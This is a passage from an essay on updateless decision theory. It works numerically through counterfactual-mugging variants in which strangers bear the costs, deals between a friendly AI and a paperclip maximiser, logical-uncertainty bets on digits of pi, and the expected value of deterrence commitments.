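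The verdict reverses if we change the story so that Omega always offers the button, and long ago rescued humanity if and only if it predicted that you would press. The policy of pressing is now worth (1 − e)L − 1, and refusing is worth eL. Naive updating gave the same figures before, but here they are the correct updateless values because humanity's survival depends on Omega's forecast of your choice. With e at 1% and L at 1,000, under the updateless rule you press, and your friends die under torture for the sake of a rescue that has already happened or failed to happen.

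## Calculating what the policy recommends when other people pay

The size of the harm, the size of the benefit and the accuracy of the predictor determine whether the updateless rule recommends a sacrifice like the one in the last version of the red button. Two constructed versions of counterfactual mugging, in which strangers bear the loss instead of the agent, show how.

### Version A: harming people here to help people elsewhere

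A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent to harm bystanders by an amount h. On heads, it gives other people a benefit b, but only if it expects that she would have complied on tails. Its forecast is right with probability p, whatever her policy is. The coin has landed tails. The agent can causally affect the bystanders but not the people in the heads branch. She has nothing to gain or lose herself, and she values everyone's welfare equally.

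| Policy | Tails (probability 0.5) | Heads (probability 0.5) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −h | b with probability p | 0.5 × (pb − h) |
| Refuse | 0 | b with probability 1 − p | 0.5 × (1 − p)b |

Subtracting the second value from the first gives 0.5 × [(2p − 1)b − h]. The updateless agent therefore complies when (2p − 1)b is greater than h. If b is 10, h is 1 and p is 0.9, complying is worth 4 and refusing is worth 0.5, so she harms the bystanders. With the same b and h, the two policies have equal value when p is 0.55.

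The factor 2p − 1 is the difference her policy makes to the probability of the benefit, which is p if she would comply and 1 − p if she wouldn't. It is also how often a predictor with accuracy p simulates the agent, if it guesses at random the rest of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a Newcomb predictor who simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. This predictor is right 75% of the time, and taking one box is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for taking both. A predictor with 90% accuracy could likewise be simulating the agent 80% of the time and guessing the rest.

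The break-even figure of 0.55 also holds for an ordinary Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested a learning agent on this problem. The agent consistently found the best policy, which is to take one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below. The break-even figure depends only on the ratio of b to h, so it is the same whether the loss is the agent's dollar or a stranger's injury.

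If the coin is biased, the decider must multiply each side of the comparison by the probability of its branch. Fallenstein (2014) gives an extreme example in *SUDT*, a simplified form of UDT. Omega's coin had one chance in 1,000 of landing as it did. You can now choose whether Omega builds an AI that gives humanity a good future or destroys the world. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have built the AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction, and destroyed the world if it predicted that you wouldn't. Under the updateless rule, you choose destruction, because that policy gives humanity a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good future and the alternative gives it 1 in 1,000. Your choice kills everyone in your branch to benefit people you cannot causally affect.

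Followers of CDT and EDT normally refuse in version A, because once the coin has landed tails, complying only does harm. But a follower of CDT may comply if she thinks she could be the predictor's simulation, just as she may take only box B in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates her with probability 0.8 on heads and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. In advance, she expects 0.5 real choices and 0.4 simulated ones. If she divides her confidence in that ratio, she is 5/9 sure that she is real and 4/9 sure that she is simulated. Complying then has an expected effect of 4/9 × 10 − 5/9 × 1, or about 3.9. She complies whenever 0.8b > h, which is the updateless condition for p = 0.9. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT can support the best advance policy in this way across a wide range of problems. They also show that this can fail where a tiny change in the agent's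 policy would make the prediction jump.

### Version B: helping people here at the expense of people elsewhere

Suppose instead that on tails the agent can take a gain b for people near her. On heads, the predictor harms people there by h if it expects she would take the gain on tails. The coin has landed tails again. This time she can causally affect the people she would help but not the people who would be harmed. The gift from Omega was a case of this kind.

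The policy of taking the gain is worth 0.5 × (b − ph). The policy of refusing is worth −0.5 × (1 − p)h, because the predictor sometimes harms people by mistake. Under the updateless rule, the agent takes the gain when b exceeds (2p − 1)h. If b is 3 and p is 0.9, she takes it when h is below 3.75.

| Harm on heads (h) | Value of taking | Value of refusing | Updateless agent | Agent that updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
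| 3.5 | −0.075 | −0.175 | takes | takes |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | refuses | takes |

When h is 3.5, the harm is larger than the gain of 3, and the updateless agent knows that her policy gives people in the heads branch a 90% chance of suffering it. She still imposes the harm, because refusing would only lower that chance to 10%. This would spare them 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 on average, which is less than the 3 she can gain for people here. If the predictor were perfect, she would refuse, because refusing would spare them the full 3.5.

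An agent that updates takes the gain in both rows, and would take it even if h were five million. She knows that the coin landed tails, so she gives no weight to the people in the heads branch.

A less accurate predictor makes the updateless agent less willing to harm the bystanders in version A and more willing to take the gain in version B. When p is one half, the forecast no longer depends on her policy, and she acts as an updating agent would.

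Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses policies can always choose to act as if she had updated, but an agent who updates can't always act as if she had chosen a policy. The first agent therefore never does worse on average, as judged by the prior. This won't persuade someone who thinks only the actual branch matters, because the average includes the branch they want to leave out.

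*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* answers that objection with a button that harms the other branch and that the agent can press however the coin lands. Using the figures from version B, suppose she can take 3 for the people around her on heads as well as on tails. In each branch, the predictor inflicts a harm of 5 if it expects that she would take the gain in the other. If she updates, she takes the gain either way, and the people around her end up with 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 on average. If she would refuse either way, they end up with −0.5. So ignoring the other branch is worse for the people in her own branch, whichever branch that is. But the argument works only if each branch is harmed for what she would do in the other. In the original version B, people in the tails branch lose nothing if she takes the gain, so she can ignore the heads branch without hurting anyone she cares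 about.

Updating can also lead people to neglect an outcome that the evidence has made unlikely but not ruled out. In another case in *SUDT*, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, it asks everyone to answer H or T. On tails, it asks one person at random. Humanity gets a good future, which everyone involved wants, if everyone answers H on heads or if the one person answers T on tails. Otherwise Omega destroys the world. Anyone who hears the question can work out that heads is now about 1,000 times as likely as tails, because on tails Omega would almost certainly have asked someone else. If they all act on those odds and expect the others to answer alike, they answer H, and humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. If they all answer T, the chance is 999 in 1,000.

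### Whose welfare the agent counts

The agent in versions A and B cares equally about people in both branches, but none of these theories requires that, since they all take her utility function as given. Suppose she gives people in the heads branch a weight of w and people near her a weight of 1. She then complies in version A when w(2p − 1)b is greater than h, and takes the gain in version B when b is greater than w(2p − 1)h. With the figures used so far, she harms the bystanders in version A if w is above 1/8. In version B, with h at 5, she refuses the gain only if w is above 3/4. An agent with a weight of 1/2 therefore harms the bystanders in version A to help people in the heads branch, but in version B she lets people in that branch suffer so that people near her can gain.

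A completely selfish agent gives no weight to anyone else in either branch. In version A she has no preference, so a dollar would be enough for her to harm the bystanders. In version B, if the gain goes to her, she takes it however large h is. But she pays $100 in the original mugging if she cares about herself in both branches, because she is the one who would have received the $10,000. Choosing by policy makes her willing to give something up to benefit herself in another branch, but it doesn't make her care about strangers.

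A commenter on *SUDT* rejected Fallenstein's advice about destroying the world by appealing to a narrower kind of selfishness. If you care only about outcomes in the world you actually inhabit, you choose the good future here, even under the updateless rule. Fallenstein accepted this, replying that "what you value is part of the problem definition" and that a decision theory shouldn't be used to correct it. But Fallenstein also noticed that a utility function can have the same effect as updating. If it gives the same fixed value to every outcome in which the decider isn't present, it leads to the same choice in the mugging as updating does.

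Fallenstein gave two reasons for not adopting such a utility function. The first was that someone who existed only as an unconscious calculation, but could still affect the real world, would presumably care what happened there. The second was that when your choice determines whether you exist as a conscious observer, the fixed value affects what you should do, even though it corresponds to nothing in ordinary updating. Both are reasons to care about the other branch, but a person who really doesn't care about it can consistently follow the updateless rule.

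Dai wrote in the same discussion that he was no longer sure UDT handled the mugging correctly, because he thought UDT was incompatible with ordinary human selfishness. If someone copies a follower of UDT, both copies care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of a typical human would care more about itself. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value only what it perceives. It could have a permanent utility function containing a detailed description of itself. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hadn't made the same observation.

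Agents of the first and last kinds refuse to pay in the mugging. In version B, an agent of the last kind would start out caring about people in both branches, but stop caring about those in the heads branch once it sees tails. Both kinds also have reason to rewrite themselves. In an example from the comments, an egoist who values only what she perceives is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, she wants that copy to give the other 2 units, but afterwards it will take the 1 unit for itself.

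### Deals with agents who want something else

In versions A and B, one agent does all the weighing. In other cases, two agents with different aims could each do better on average by serving the other's aims in one branch. Ordinary insurance is similar. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that risk-averse people can all prefer to pay into a common pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss. They sign up before they know who that will be, whereas under the updateless rule, an agent may owe something under a deal she never signed, if signing would have been worthwhile.

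*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* describes a programmer who tosses a coin to decide which of two AI systems to start. One has goals aligned with human values, and the other wants only to make paperclips. They are otherwise identical. The coin selects the friendly one, which later learns about the toss. A reply to the post suggests that the friendly AI should turn 60% of the universe into paperclips, assuming that the paperclip maximiser would have left 40% to humanity if the coin had selected it. This deal would guarantee the maximiser 60% and humanity 40%, instead of giving each an even chance of everything. Humanity gains if the first parts of the universe are worth much more than the later ones. For instance, if the value of a share is its square root, 40% is worth 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the gamble. If value is proportional to the share, humanity loses.

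The friendly system's choice leaves the people in its own branch with 40% of the universe when they could have had all of it. The people who gain are in the other branch, which the system cannot causally affect. A commenter objected that the system has no reason to make this choice if it cares only about its own universe.

Each system must also be able to tell that the other would keep the deal. The reply assumes that each knows the other's program. Each searches for a proof that one of them keeps the deal if and only if the other does, and keeps the deal if it finds one within a million steps. When both programs use this rule, such a proof exists by a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, so both keep the deal. If one program is written to cheat, no such proof exists and neither system gives anything up.

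The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Martín Soto discussed a more extreme deal. Ngo had asked which values the earlier standpoint should have, and Soto worried that an agent unsure of its values would end up serving whichever were easiest to satisfy. Ngo replied that UDT already has similar consequences. In his example, there are two possible worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and one where the reverse is true. A paperclip maximiser finds itself in the lollipop world. A lollipop maximiser tells it that, before knowing which world they were in, it committed to giving everything to paperclip maximisers in the other world, as long as they would do the same for it in this one. The lollipop maximiser now asks for everything, and Ngo says that under UDT the paperclip maximiser should hand everything over.

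A hypothetical example shows why. Each maximiser has one unit of resources, enough to make 10 of the easy product or 1 of the hard one, and the worlds are equally likely in advance.

| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Lollipops easy | 1 paperclip, 10 lollipops | 20 lollipops |
| Paperclips easy | 10 paperclips, 1 lollipop | 20 paperclips |
| Average of each product | 5.5 | 10 |

Both do better on average under the deal, even though the paperclip maximiser ends up with nothing in the world where it has to make the sacrifice. Soto responded that this depends on the prior, and that nobody has a privileged way of choosing one. With these figures, the paperclip maximiser gains from the deal only if its prior for the paperclip world is above 1/11.

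Ngo and Soto disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. Ngo considered a pain-maximiser who points out that pain is much easier to create than pleasure in this world, and asks for all your resources on the same grounds. He thought agreeing would be "nuts", and that accepting some deals of this kind doesn't commit you to accepting all of them. Soto answered that an agent who simply maximises expected value will accept whenever its beliefs make the deal a good one. Declaring that it will never have such beliefs only moves the problem to how it forms its beliefs.

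Applying the same figures to the pain-maximiser partly resolves this. Suppose a unit of resources makes 10 units of pain or 1 of pleasure here, and 10 of pleasure or 1 of pain in the other world, and that you value pleasure as much as you dislike pain. Without a deal, the totals are −9 here and +9 there. With a deal, they are −20 and +20. The average is zero either way, so you gain nothing from the deal, and you should refuse it if you think pain is even slightly worse than pleasure is good. The paperclip maximiser gained because it didn't mind lollipops, whereas you do mind pain. Ngo can therefore refuse the pain-maximiser's deal without being inconsistent.

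But suppose a unit of resources makes 30 units of pleasure in the other world. The average is now 10 without the deal and 20 with it. Under the updateless rule, you hand everything over, and people here suffer 20 units of pain instead of 10. You can causally affect those people, but not the people who would have enjoyed the pleasure. Soto is right that large enough figures always produce this result for an agent that maximises expected value.

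### Finding the numbers

In versions A and B, the agent needs to put h and b on one scale, which means deciding how one person's injury compares with another person's benefit. The formulas take this moral judgement as an input. Two agents with different aims can each check whether a deal benefits them without such a comparison, but they need one to choose between possible deals. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, so the utilities alone don't determine an exchange rate between paperclips and lollipops.

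Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies this problem for agents in distant parts of the universe who can't interact. He shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. The weights determine who loses out. If a paperclip counts 20 times as much as a lollipop in Ngo's example, both maximisers should make only paperclips, and the lollipop maximiser would be better off with no deal. Treutlein warns that this can happen when agents choose weights by putting every utility function on a standard scale. He prefers a bargaining rule that starts from what each agent would get without a deal.

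Treutlein also finds that the gains shrink as each party becomes less confident that the other exists. If value rises with the square root of resources, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of that confidence, partly because each party also gives less to the other. A deal that helps both parties may still leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and agents who check only that they each benefit could miss that loss.

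The predictor's accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 90% of people refuse in version A, and the predictor always forecasts refusal. It is right 90% of the time, but an agent who complies harms the bystanders for nothing, because the predictor never expects anyone to comply. The factor 2p − 1 is correct only when the predictor is equally good at recognising compliers and refusers. Otherwise the agent must replace it with the probability that the predictor expects compliance from a complier, minus the probability that it expects compliance from a refuser. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) proves that a participant's own chance of having been correctly predicted equals the predictor's overall accuracy under certain assumptions, including a symmetry in her prior beliefs. A good track record alone therefore does not justify harming someone.

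Finally, the recommendation depends on c, the probability that the offer is genuine, given that someone has made it. In version A, complying with a false offer harms bystanders within the agent's reach with no chance of a benefit, so doubt counts against complying. She should comply only if c(2p − 1)b is greater than h. With b at 10, h at 1 and p at 0.9, c must be above 12.5%. In version B, doubt makes her more willing to risk harming people beyond her reach, because she can see the gain but has only the predictor's word for the harm. With h at 5, she takes the gain unless c is at least 75%.

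The original puzzle avoids this issue by making Omega perfectly honest. Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* soon proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks you to murder 15 people and would have explained how to build a safe AI had the coin landed the other way. One reply was that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. Others objected that this avoids the question of what you should do if the offer is real. The reply is also weaker than it seems, because if the promised benefit is eight billion lives and p is 0.9, the updateless rule recommends the murders unless c is below about one in 430 million.

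A better reason for refusing may be that an opposite offer is about as likely. Another commenter imagined No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused to pay Omega. A follow-up calculated that, with perfect predictors and a prize ten times the payment, paying is the best policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. The same threshold applies to version A with b at 10 and h at 1, if a rival predictor gives 10 to strangers whenever it expects you to refuse. No-mega still matters to an updateless agent after Omega has appeared, though some commenters thought otherwise. She also counts the worlds in which she meets only No-mega, so she has to consider how likely each predictor seemed before either appeared.

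## Choosing the standpoint from which the policy is judged

Most of the calculations so far start just before a coin toss, when heads and tails are equally likely. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where that 0.5 comes from. Omega says the coin is fair, so anyone who has heard about the game but not the result can assign 0.5 to each side. But the person Omega asks for money has heard the result. She can return to 0.5 only by setting aside part of what she knows, and she could also set aside less or much more.

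The agent's choice of standpoint can determine whether she hurts people. In a constructed extension of version A, the harm to the bystanders near her is again 1. The benefit to people in the heads branch, whom she cannot causally affect, is 10, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin at night and covers it. In the morning, a witness who is right 95% of the time tells the agent that it landed tails. At noon, the predictor uncovers the coin, showing tails, and asks her to comply.

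| Standpoint | Probability of heads | Value of complying on tails | Value of refusing on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, before the toss | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Morning, after the witness's report | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

The updateless rule requires the harm if she judges her policy from the night before, but forbids it if she judges from the morning. The verdict changes when the probability of heads falls below one in nine.

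Moving the standpoint changes the verdict here because the witness's report was evidence about the toss. If the witness had told her only that the coin was silver, the odds of heads would have stayed the same, and so would the verdict.

### From the toss back to childhood

The moment before the toss is a natural choice, because anyone who knew about the game by then would commit to paying. But in Nesov's puzzle, you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that you may never have known about the game without also knowing the result. In that case, nobody ever occupied the standpoint just before the toss, and whoever judges the policy has to decide which facts that standpoint includes.

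*Two Types of Updatelessness* classifies problems by who gets the gain. In "all-upside" problems, an agent who decides from an earlier standpoint does better even by the beliefs she has when she acts. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves she no longer believes in, and the claim that there is a gain depends entirely on her prior. A decision theory can recommend updateless choices in all-upside problems only, as the post says asymptotic decision theory did. Version A is a mixed-upside problem because the people who gain are in a branch the agent has ruled out, so an agent following a theory of this kind would leave the bystanders alone.

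The agent could instead judge the policy by the beliefs she began life with. All her decisions would then have the same starting point, and she could not have committed herself any earlier. Carlsmith doubts this approach because children are ignorant and often believe things they later reject, such as religious teachings.

In a hypothetical case, a girl thinks a certain god is as likely to exist as not. If he exists, she will keep her faith, and he will help ten strangers if he foresees that she would have injured a neighbour had she lost it. In fact he does not exist, and she grows up and loses her faith. If helping or injuring one person counts as 1, then by her childhood beliefs the policy of injuring the neighbour has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and the policy of refusing has a value of 0. Judged by those beliefs, she should injure a neighbour she can affect for the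 sake of ten people who would exist only if the religion were true. If she updated, she would have stopped counting those people when she stopped believing.

### A coin that would have turned the sky green

Fallenstein devised a case in which no human standpoint is early enough. Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. As before, Omega asks you for $100, and it would have given you $10,000 under a green sky if it had predicted that you would pay under a blue one.

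In 2010, Fallenstein argued that you should refuse to pay. You and every other human being have always seen a blue sky, so everyone has always had enough information to conclude that paying would bring no benefit. Nobody has therefore ever had a reason to become someone who would pay, and paying can't be justified here on the grounds that you would have committed to it earlier.

Fallenstein later decided that you should pay after all, partly because of the idea of an l-zombie, or "logical zombie". An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. In principle, a program could compute everything this person would think and do, including saying "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it. If consciousness requires something physical to carry out the computation, an l-zombie has no experiences.

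If the coin had turned the sky green, the people who know only a blue sky would be l-zombies. Omega could still work out what they would have done, without simulating them in enough detail to make them conscious, and act on the answer. Their choices would therefore affect real people under the green sky. If the l-zombies reasoned that they were conscious, so they existed and could ignore the green-sky world, the real people would lose the money.

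You are real, and your green-sky counterparts are the l-zombies. But they reason as you do, and there is no way to make only real people update on their own existence. Fallenstein concluded that everyone should pay, without claiming that l-zombies are likely to exist. The other reason Fallenstein changed position was the red-button case, in which naive updating leads to torture.

The same argument applies when the harm falls on other people. Suppose Omega asks you to harm bystanders by 1, and would have given 10 to people under a green sky. If you judge the policy knowing the colour of the sky, the green-sky world has probability zero and you should refuse. If you set aside everything you have ever observed, it has probability one half and you should comply. The bystanders then suffer because of a gamble whose odds no human has ever been in a position to consider even, and the people it was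 meant to help are out of causal reach.

An agent who sets aside all her observations has no evidence about how common predictors like Omega are, or whether most of them reward compliance or refusal. Her probabilities have to come from the prior alone, whereas the 0.5 in the morning-and-night example came from what people know about coins.

### Bets on a digit of pi

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose nobody has calculated the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega will ask you for $100. If it is odd, Omega will give you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid if the digit had been even. Omega then calculates the digit and tells you it is even. Before the calculation, you could reasonably give each possibility a probability of one half. If you judge the policy from a standpoint that excludes logical knowledge as well as observations, you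 still give each a probability of one half, so you pay.

Unlike the result of a coin toss, whether a digit is even or odd could not have been different, so the people who would have gained are in an impossible world. The formula for version A does not include this difference, so with the same figures as before, complying is still worth 4 and refusing 0.5. The agent therefore harms bystanders within her reach for the sake of people who could not have existed. Carlsmith deliberately uses such bets because they make it harder to defend the sacrifice by appealing to versions of yourself in other branches.

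Not every version of UDT leads to this result. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai explains that the early versions updated on logical facts. UDT2 was a later attempt to change that, which Dai does not find very satisfying.

It is also hard to say what the predictor is supposed to predict. Soto points out that with an ordinary coin, Omega can give your decision procedure a false report of tails and see what you would do. With a digit of pi, you could calculate the digit yourself and notice the report was false. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the part of your thinking that does the calculation, and nobody has a principled way to identify that part.

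Ngo asks what would happen if Omega bet on whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. Your knowledge of that fact is closely connected to much of your other mathematical ability, so Omega could not change it without changing much else. Omega would need to define what you would have done if there had been finitely many primes, and you would have to accept that definition as fair. Without such a definition, Ngo finds paying less tempting. The factor 2p − 1 in version A would also have no clear meaning, because p is how often the forecast is right and nothing would determine whether a forecast was right.

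Another objection comes from repeating the bet. If Omega returns every week, points to the same digit and asks for another $100, a fully updateless theory has you pay every time, which comes to $5,200 a year. In version A, you would harm bystanders every week. You might begin to feel you were wasting money, or injuring people, for a world that isn't real. The prize in the other world would also recur every week, so repetition doesn't change which policy has the higher value. But it does make it harder to keep taking seriously the possibility that the digit is odd.

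### What a distant standpoint might demand

Carlsmith worries that nobody knows which policy someone would choose from a very ignorant standpoint, and this concerns him more than a theory sometimes requiring people to accept a certain loss, which he doesn't consider enough reason to reject it. He imagines a soul waiting to enter a random world, and asks what it knows about logic and how likely it thinks it is to be born as a square circle. The soul might want the hitchhiker to pay the driver, or to refuse even a free lift to discourage her younger self from going into the desert. Or it might want her to carve statues of square circles in the sand and burn herself as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods.

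An updateless agent can't always dismiss an option she knows will only do harm, as people normally do, because any harm could be worthwhile if it brings a large enough benefit in some other world. If the heads branch in version A has a prior probability of one in a million, she should still harm the bystanders when the benefit on heads is more than about 1.25 million times as large as the harm. She could reply that an opposite predictor is just as likely, as with No-mega. But if her standpoint excludes all evidence, she has no evidence for that either.

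Soto argues that there is a general trade-off between using a piece of information to respond to the world as it is and ignoring it to coordinate with versions of yourself who would have learned something different. You can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned. Deciding in advance means deciding while you are still ignorant, and other agents may give you a reason to hurry.

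Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information unless someone punishes her for having it. She responds to each new fact as her past self would have wanted. Her response may not be the best one for the branch she is in, but Yudkowsky thinks that is the wrong standard for rational choice.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn. He objected that her prior determines which facts will influence her actions, that it may do so badly, and that no rule for choosing those facts works whatever one's beliefs are. Both points apply to the woman who lost her faith. She can use new evidence about her neighbour, for example by refusing if the injury would be worse than she had thought. But evidence that there is no god can't reduce the weight she gives to the world in which he exists, because she fixed that weight as a child. Ngo similarly likens a commitment to a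 part of the mind that still votes on decisions but no longer learns.

### Whose values the standpoint uses

An agent needs values as well as probabilities to compare policies. In UDT2, as Ngo describes it, you return to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly search for the best policy, and then apply it to what you know now. He finds it suspicious that you use your present utility function throughout. If you have gone back so far that you don't know who you are, he asks, "how are you meant to know what you care about?"

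One solution is to choose a policy that covers every set of values you might turn out to have, but this requires weighing the satisfaction of one possible self against that of another, and there is no standard way to do so. Ngo concludes that you would have to return to an earlier set of preferences as well, including preferences about how your values should develop. He says this brings UDT closer to being an ethical theory.

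One reply to Ngo was that UDT's developers assumed an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge. That assumption suits a program with a fixed goal, but people acquire their values over time.

The choice of standpoint can determine whether the agent harms someone. With the usual figures for version A, she complies only if she gives people in the heads branch more than one eighth of the weight she gives to people near her. Suppose she now gives them one tenth, because the people near her are her friends and neighbours. She refuses if she judges by her present values. Before she knew who her friends would be, she might have weighed everyone equally, and by those values she should comply and harm her friends and neighbours.

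### Going back only part of the way

A partly updateless agent updates on some kinds of information and not others. One suggestion, made in reply to Soto, is that she update on the results of her own calculations but not on observations. She would still pay when Omega's coin landed tails, but would refuse if the bet depended on a digit of pi that she had calculated herself. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The person who suggested this accepted that the agent would miss out on some bets.

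Soto answered that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. The agent could read the digit on a screen, which is an observation, or work it out in her head, which is a calculation. She knows the same fact either way, yet whether she harms the bystanders in version A could depend on how she learned it.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the subject as "commitment theory", in which the agent's task is to cooperate with her past self. If that is why she should follow the policy, it must be judged from the standpoint of someone who existed. She would then have no reason to harm anyone for the sake of people under a green sky, since none of her past selves could have wanted her to.

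Dai has suggested keeping the early standpoint but caring less about the other branch. Suppose Omega's prize is $101 instead of $10,000, and the payment is still $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50. An agent who cares less about the other branch refuses unless she gives it more than about 99% of the weight she gives her own. With the original prize, she would pay if she gave it more than 1%. This approach rules out sacrifices that look barely worthwhile in advance, but not those that promise very large benefits.

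Dai also considers splitting the utility function into an updateless concern for others and a concern for oneself that changes with what the agent observes. Such an agent could refuse to give Omega her own $100, because after tails she no longer cares about the self who would have won. But version A doesn't involve her own welfare, so she would still count the people in the heads branch in full and harm the bystanders for their sake.

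### Whether the other branch exists

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* traces much of the disagreement to beliefs about what exists. In its main example, a predictor blackmails an AI as soon as the AI is created. The predictor threatens only those it expects to pay, but this AI has had no chance to commit to refusing. According to the post, the advice to refuse makes sense only with an unusual claim about reality. One such claim is that other branches exist and refusing makes things better there. Another is that there is only one reality, and refusing makes it the case that the threat never happened. A third is that the AI is an abstract computation whose result determines what happens in the physical world.

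These claims have different implications for version A. If other branches exist, the people who gain on heads are as real as the bystanders. If there is only one reality, the coin landed tails in it and complying can't change that, so the bystanders suffer and nobody benefits. If the agent may be an abstract computation, she can't be sure the bystanders in front of her exist. The coin may have landed heads in the real world, and the predictor may be working out what she would have done.

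That last possibility resembles Fallenstein's argument about l-zombies, and the post raises a difficulty for it. To reach the same figures as the updateless rule, the agent must give no weight to the fact that she is having experiences. If she treats her experiences as even slight evidence that her own branch is the real one, the people in that branch count for more in her calculation. Most people would consider their own experience very strong evidence of this.

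Some people who replied to the post denied that updateless choice needs any such claim. They said an agent might regard an act as good because it belongs to the best overall strategy. One of them cited a poker player whose strategy calls for sometimes folding at random, even in a hand where raising would pay better. The post's author answered that poker players usually meet again and learn from each other, which gives them ordinary reasons to stick to a strategy.

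In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left open whether all mathematical structures exist physically or whether we just have preferences about them, in which case they needn't exist. The post's author considers the second option a formal trick, because people care only about things they feel are in some way real. That may be true of most people, but an agent could still have such preferences. If she does, and the heads branch doesn't exist, complying in version A satisfies one of her preferences but harms real people and benefits no one else.

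Dai adds that believing in all possible worlds doesn't support bets on digits of pi, since the idea that impossible worlds exist seems to make no sense. The post's author suggested that the agent might be mistaken about the digit, so the world where it is odd could be the real one. But this justifies giving that world only as much weight as she doubts the calculation. With the usual figures for version A, she would need to think the calculation had more than a one in nine chance of being wrong.

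Whether the intended beneficiaries exist can matter just as much when the decider can causally affect them. In an online discussion about simulated people, one participant imagined that our world is a computer simulation. A golden tablet appears, with a message that Omega has threatened the outer world, where the computer is. You can press a button that destroys our world and spares the outer one. If you don't, Omega will roll a die and, on a three or higher, destroy both. You can causally affect everyone involved, but the tablet is your only evidence of Omega's threat. If the outer world contains ten times as much of value as ours, pressing has the higher expected value when the tablet has more than about a 14% chance of being true. Another participant thought a sensible agent would not press the button, because she knows what it would do to this world and has no grounds for confidence about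 the other.

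## Committing to punish, and carrying it out

In most of the cases so far, a predictor such as Omega sets the terms and the agent decides whether to go along with them, but an agent who makes a threat sets the terms herself. She says she will punish a certain act, hoping that anyone considering it will foresee the punishment and hold back. If someone does it anyway, the punishment comes too late to influence that decision, and many of the people who suffer may have had no part in it, as with the threat to bomb an invader's capital.

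### When a threat is worth making

In a hypothetical example, a country has a 10% chance of being attacked. If it commits to retaliating, and possible attackers can tell that it is serious, the chance falls to 1%. An attack would do 100 units of harm to the country's own people. Retaliation would protect nobody and would do 500 units of harm, all of it to ordinary people in the attacking country who had no say in the attack.

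| Policy | Chance of attack | Expected loss at home | Expected loss to bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Commitment to retaliate | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Under the updateless rule, the country commits to retaliating, because this lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6. If an attack comes anyway, the country retaliates. By then the attack has already caused a loss of 100, and retaliating adds another 500 for no benefit. Followers of CDT and EDT would not retaliate at that point unless something had bound them to do so.

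The total expected loss falls only because the policy reduces it by 9 for the country's own people, which is more than the 5 it adds for the bystanders. The bystanders would be better off without the policy, even before anyone knows whether an attack will come.

If every possible attacker foresaw the retaliation and wanted to avoid it, nobody would attack and the country would never have to retaliate. The remaining 1% must therefore come from attackers who misjudge the country or don't care what it does in return. The country might also retaliate after a false alarm, which would impose a loss of 500 on the bystanders. The next table adds these problems to the example, assuming that some attackers ignore the threat and that nine in ten of the others still hold back.

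| Change to the example | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | commit |
| 0.5% chance of a false alarm | 10 | 8.5 | commit |
| 1% chance of a false alarm | 10 | 11 | don't commit |
| One attacker in ten ignores the threat | 10 | 11.4 | don't commit |

The threat does more harm than good if the chance of a false alarm passes 0.8%, or if more than about 7% of possible attackers ignore it. A country that doesn't know both rates fairly precisely can't tell whether its threat does more good than harm.

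A more selective policy may do better. Retaliating against attackers who would have attacked regardless deters no one, so if the country can recognise them, it should leave their people alone. If one attacker in ten is of this kind, this reduces the loss from 11.4 to 6.4 and makes the commitment worthwhile again. But other attackers would then have a reason to pretend that threats don't affect them.

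The country should also consider milder threats. Suppose it could threaten a retaliation that costs bystanders only 100, and this reduced the chance of attack to 2%. The expected loss would be 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is better than 6, even though attacks would be twice as likely. The updateless rule recommends the best available policy, so a terrible threat isn't justified just because it is better than no threat.

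### Kavka's paradoxes

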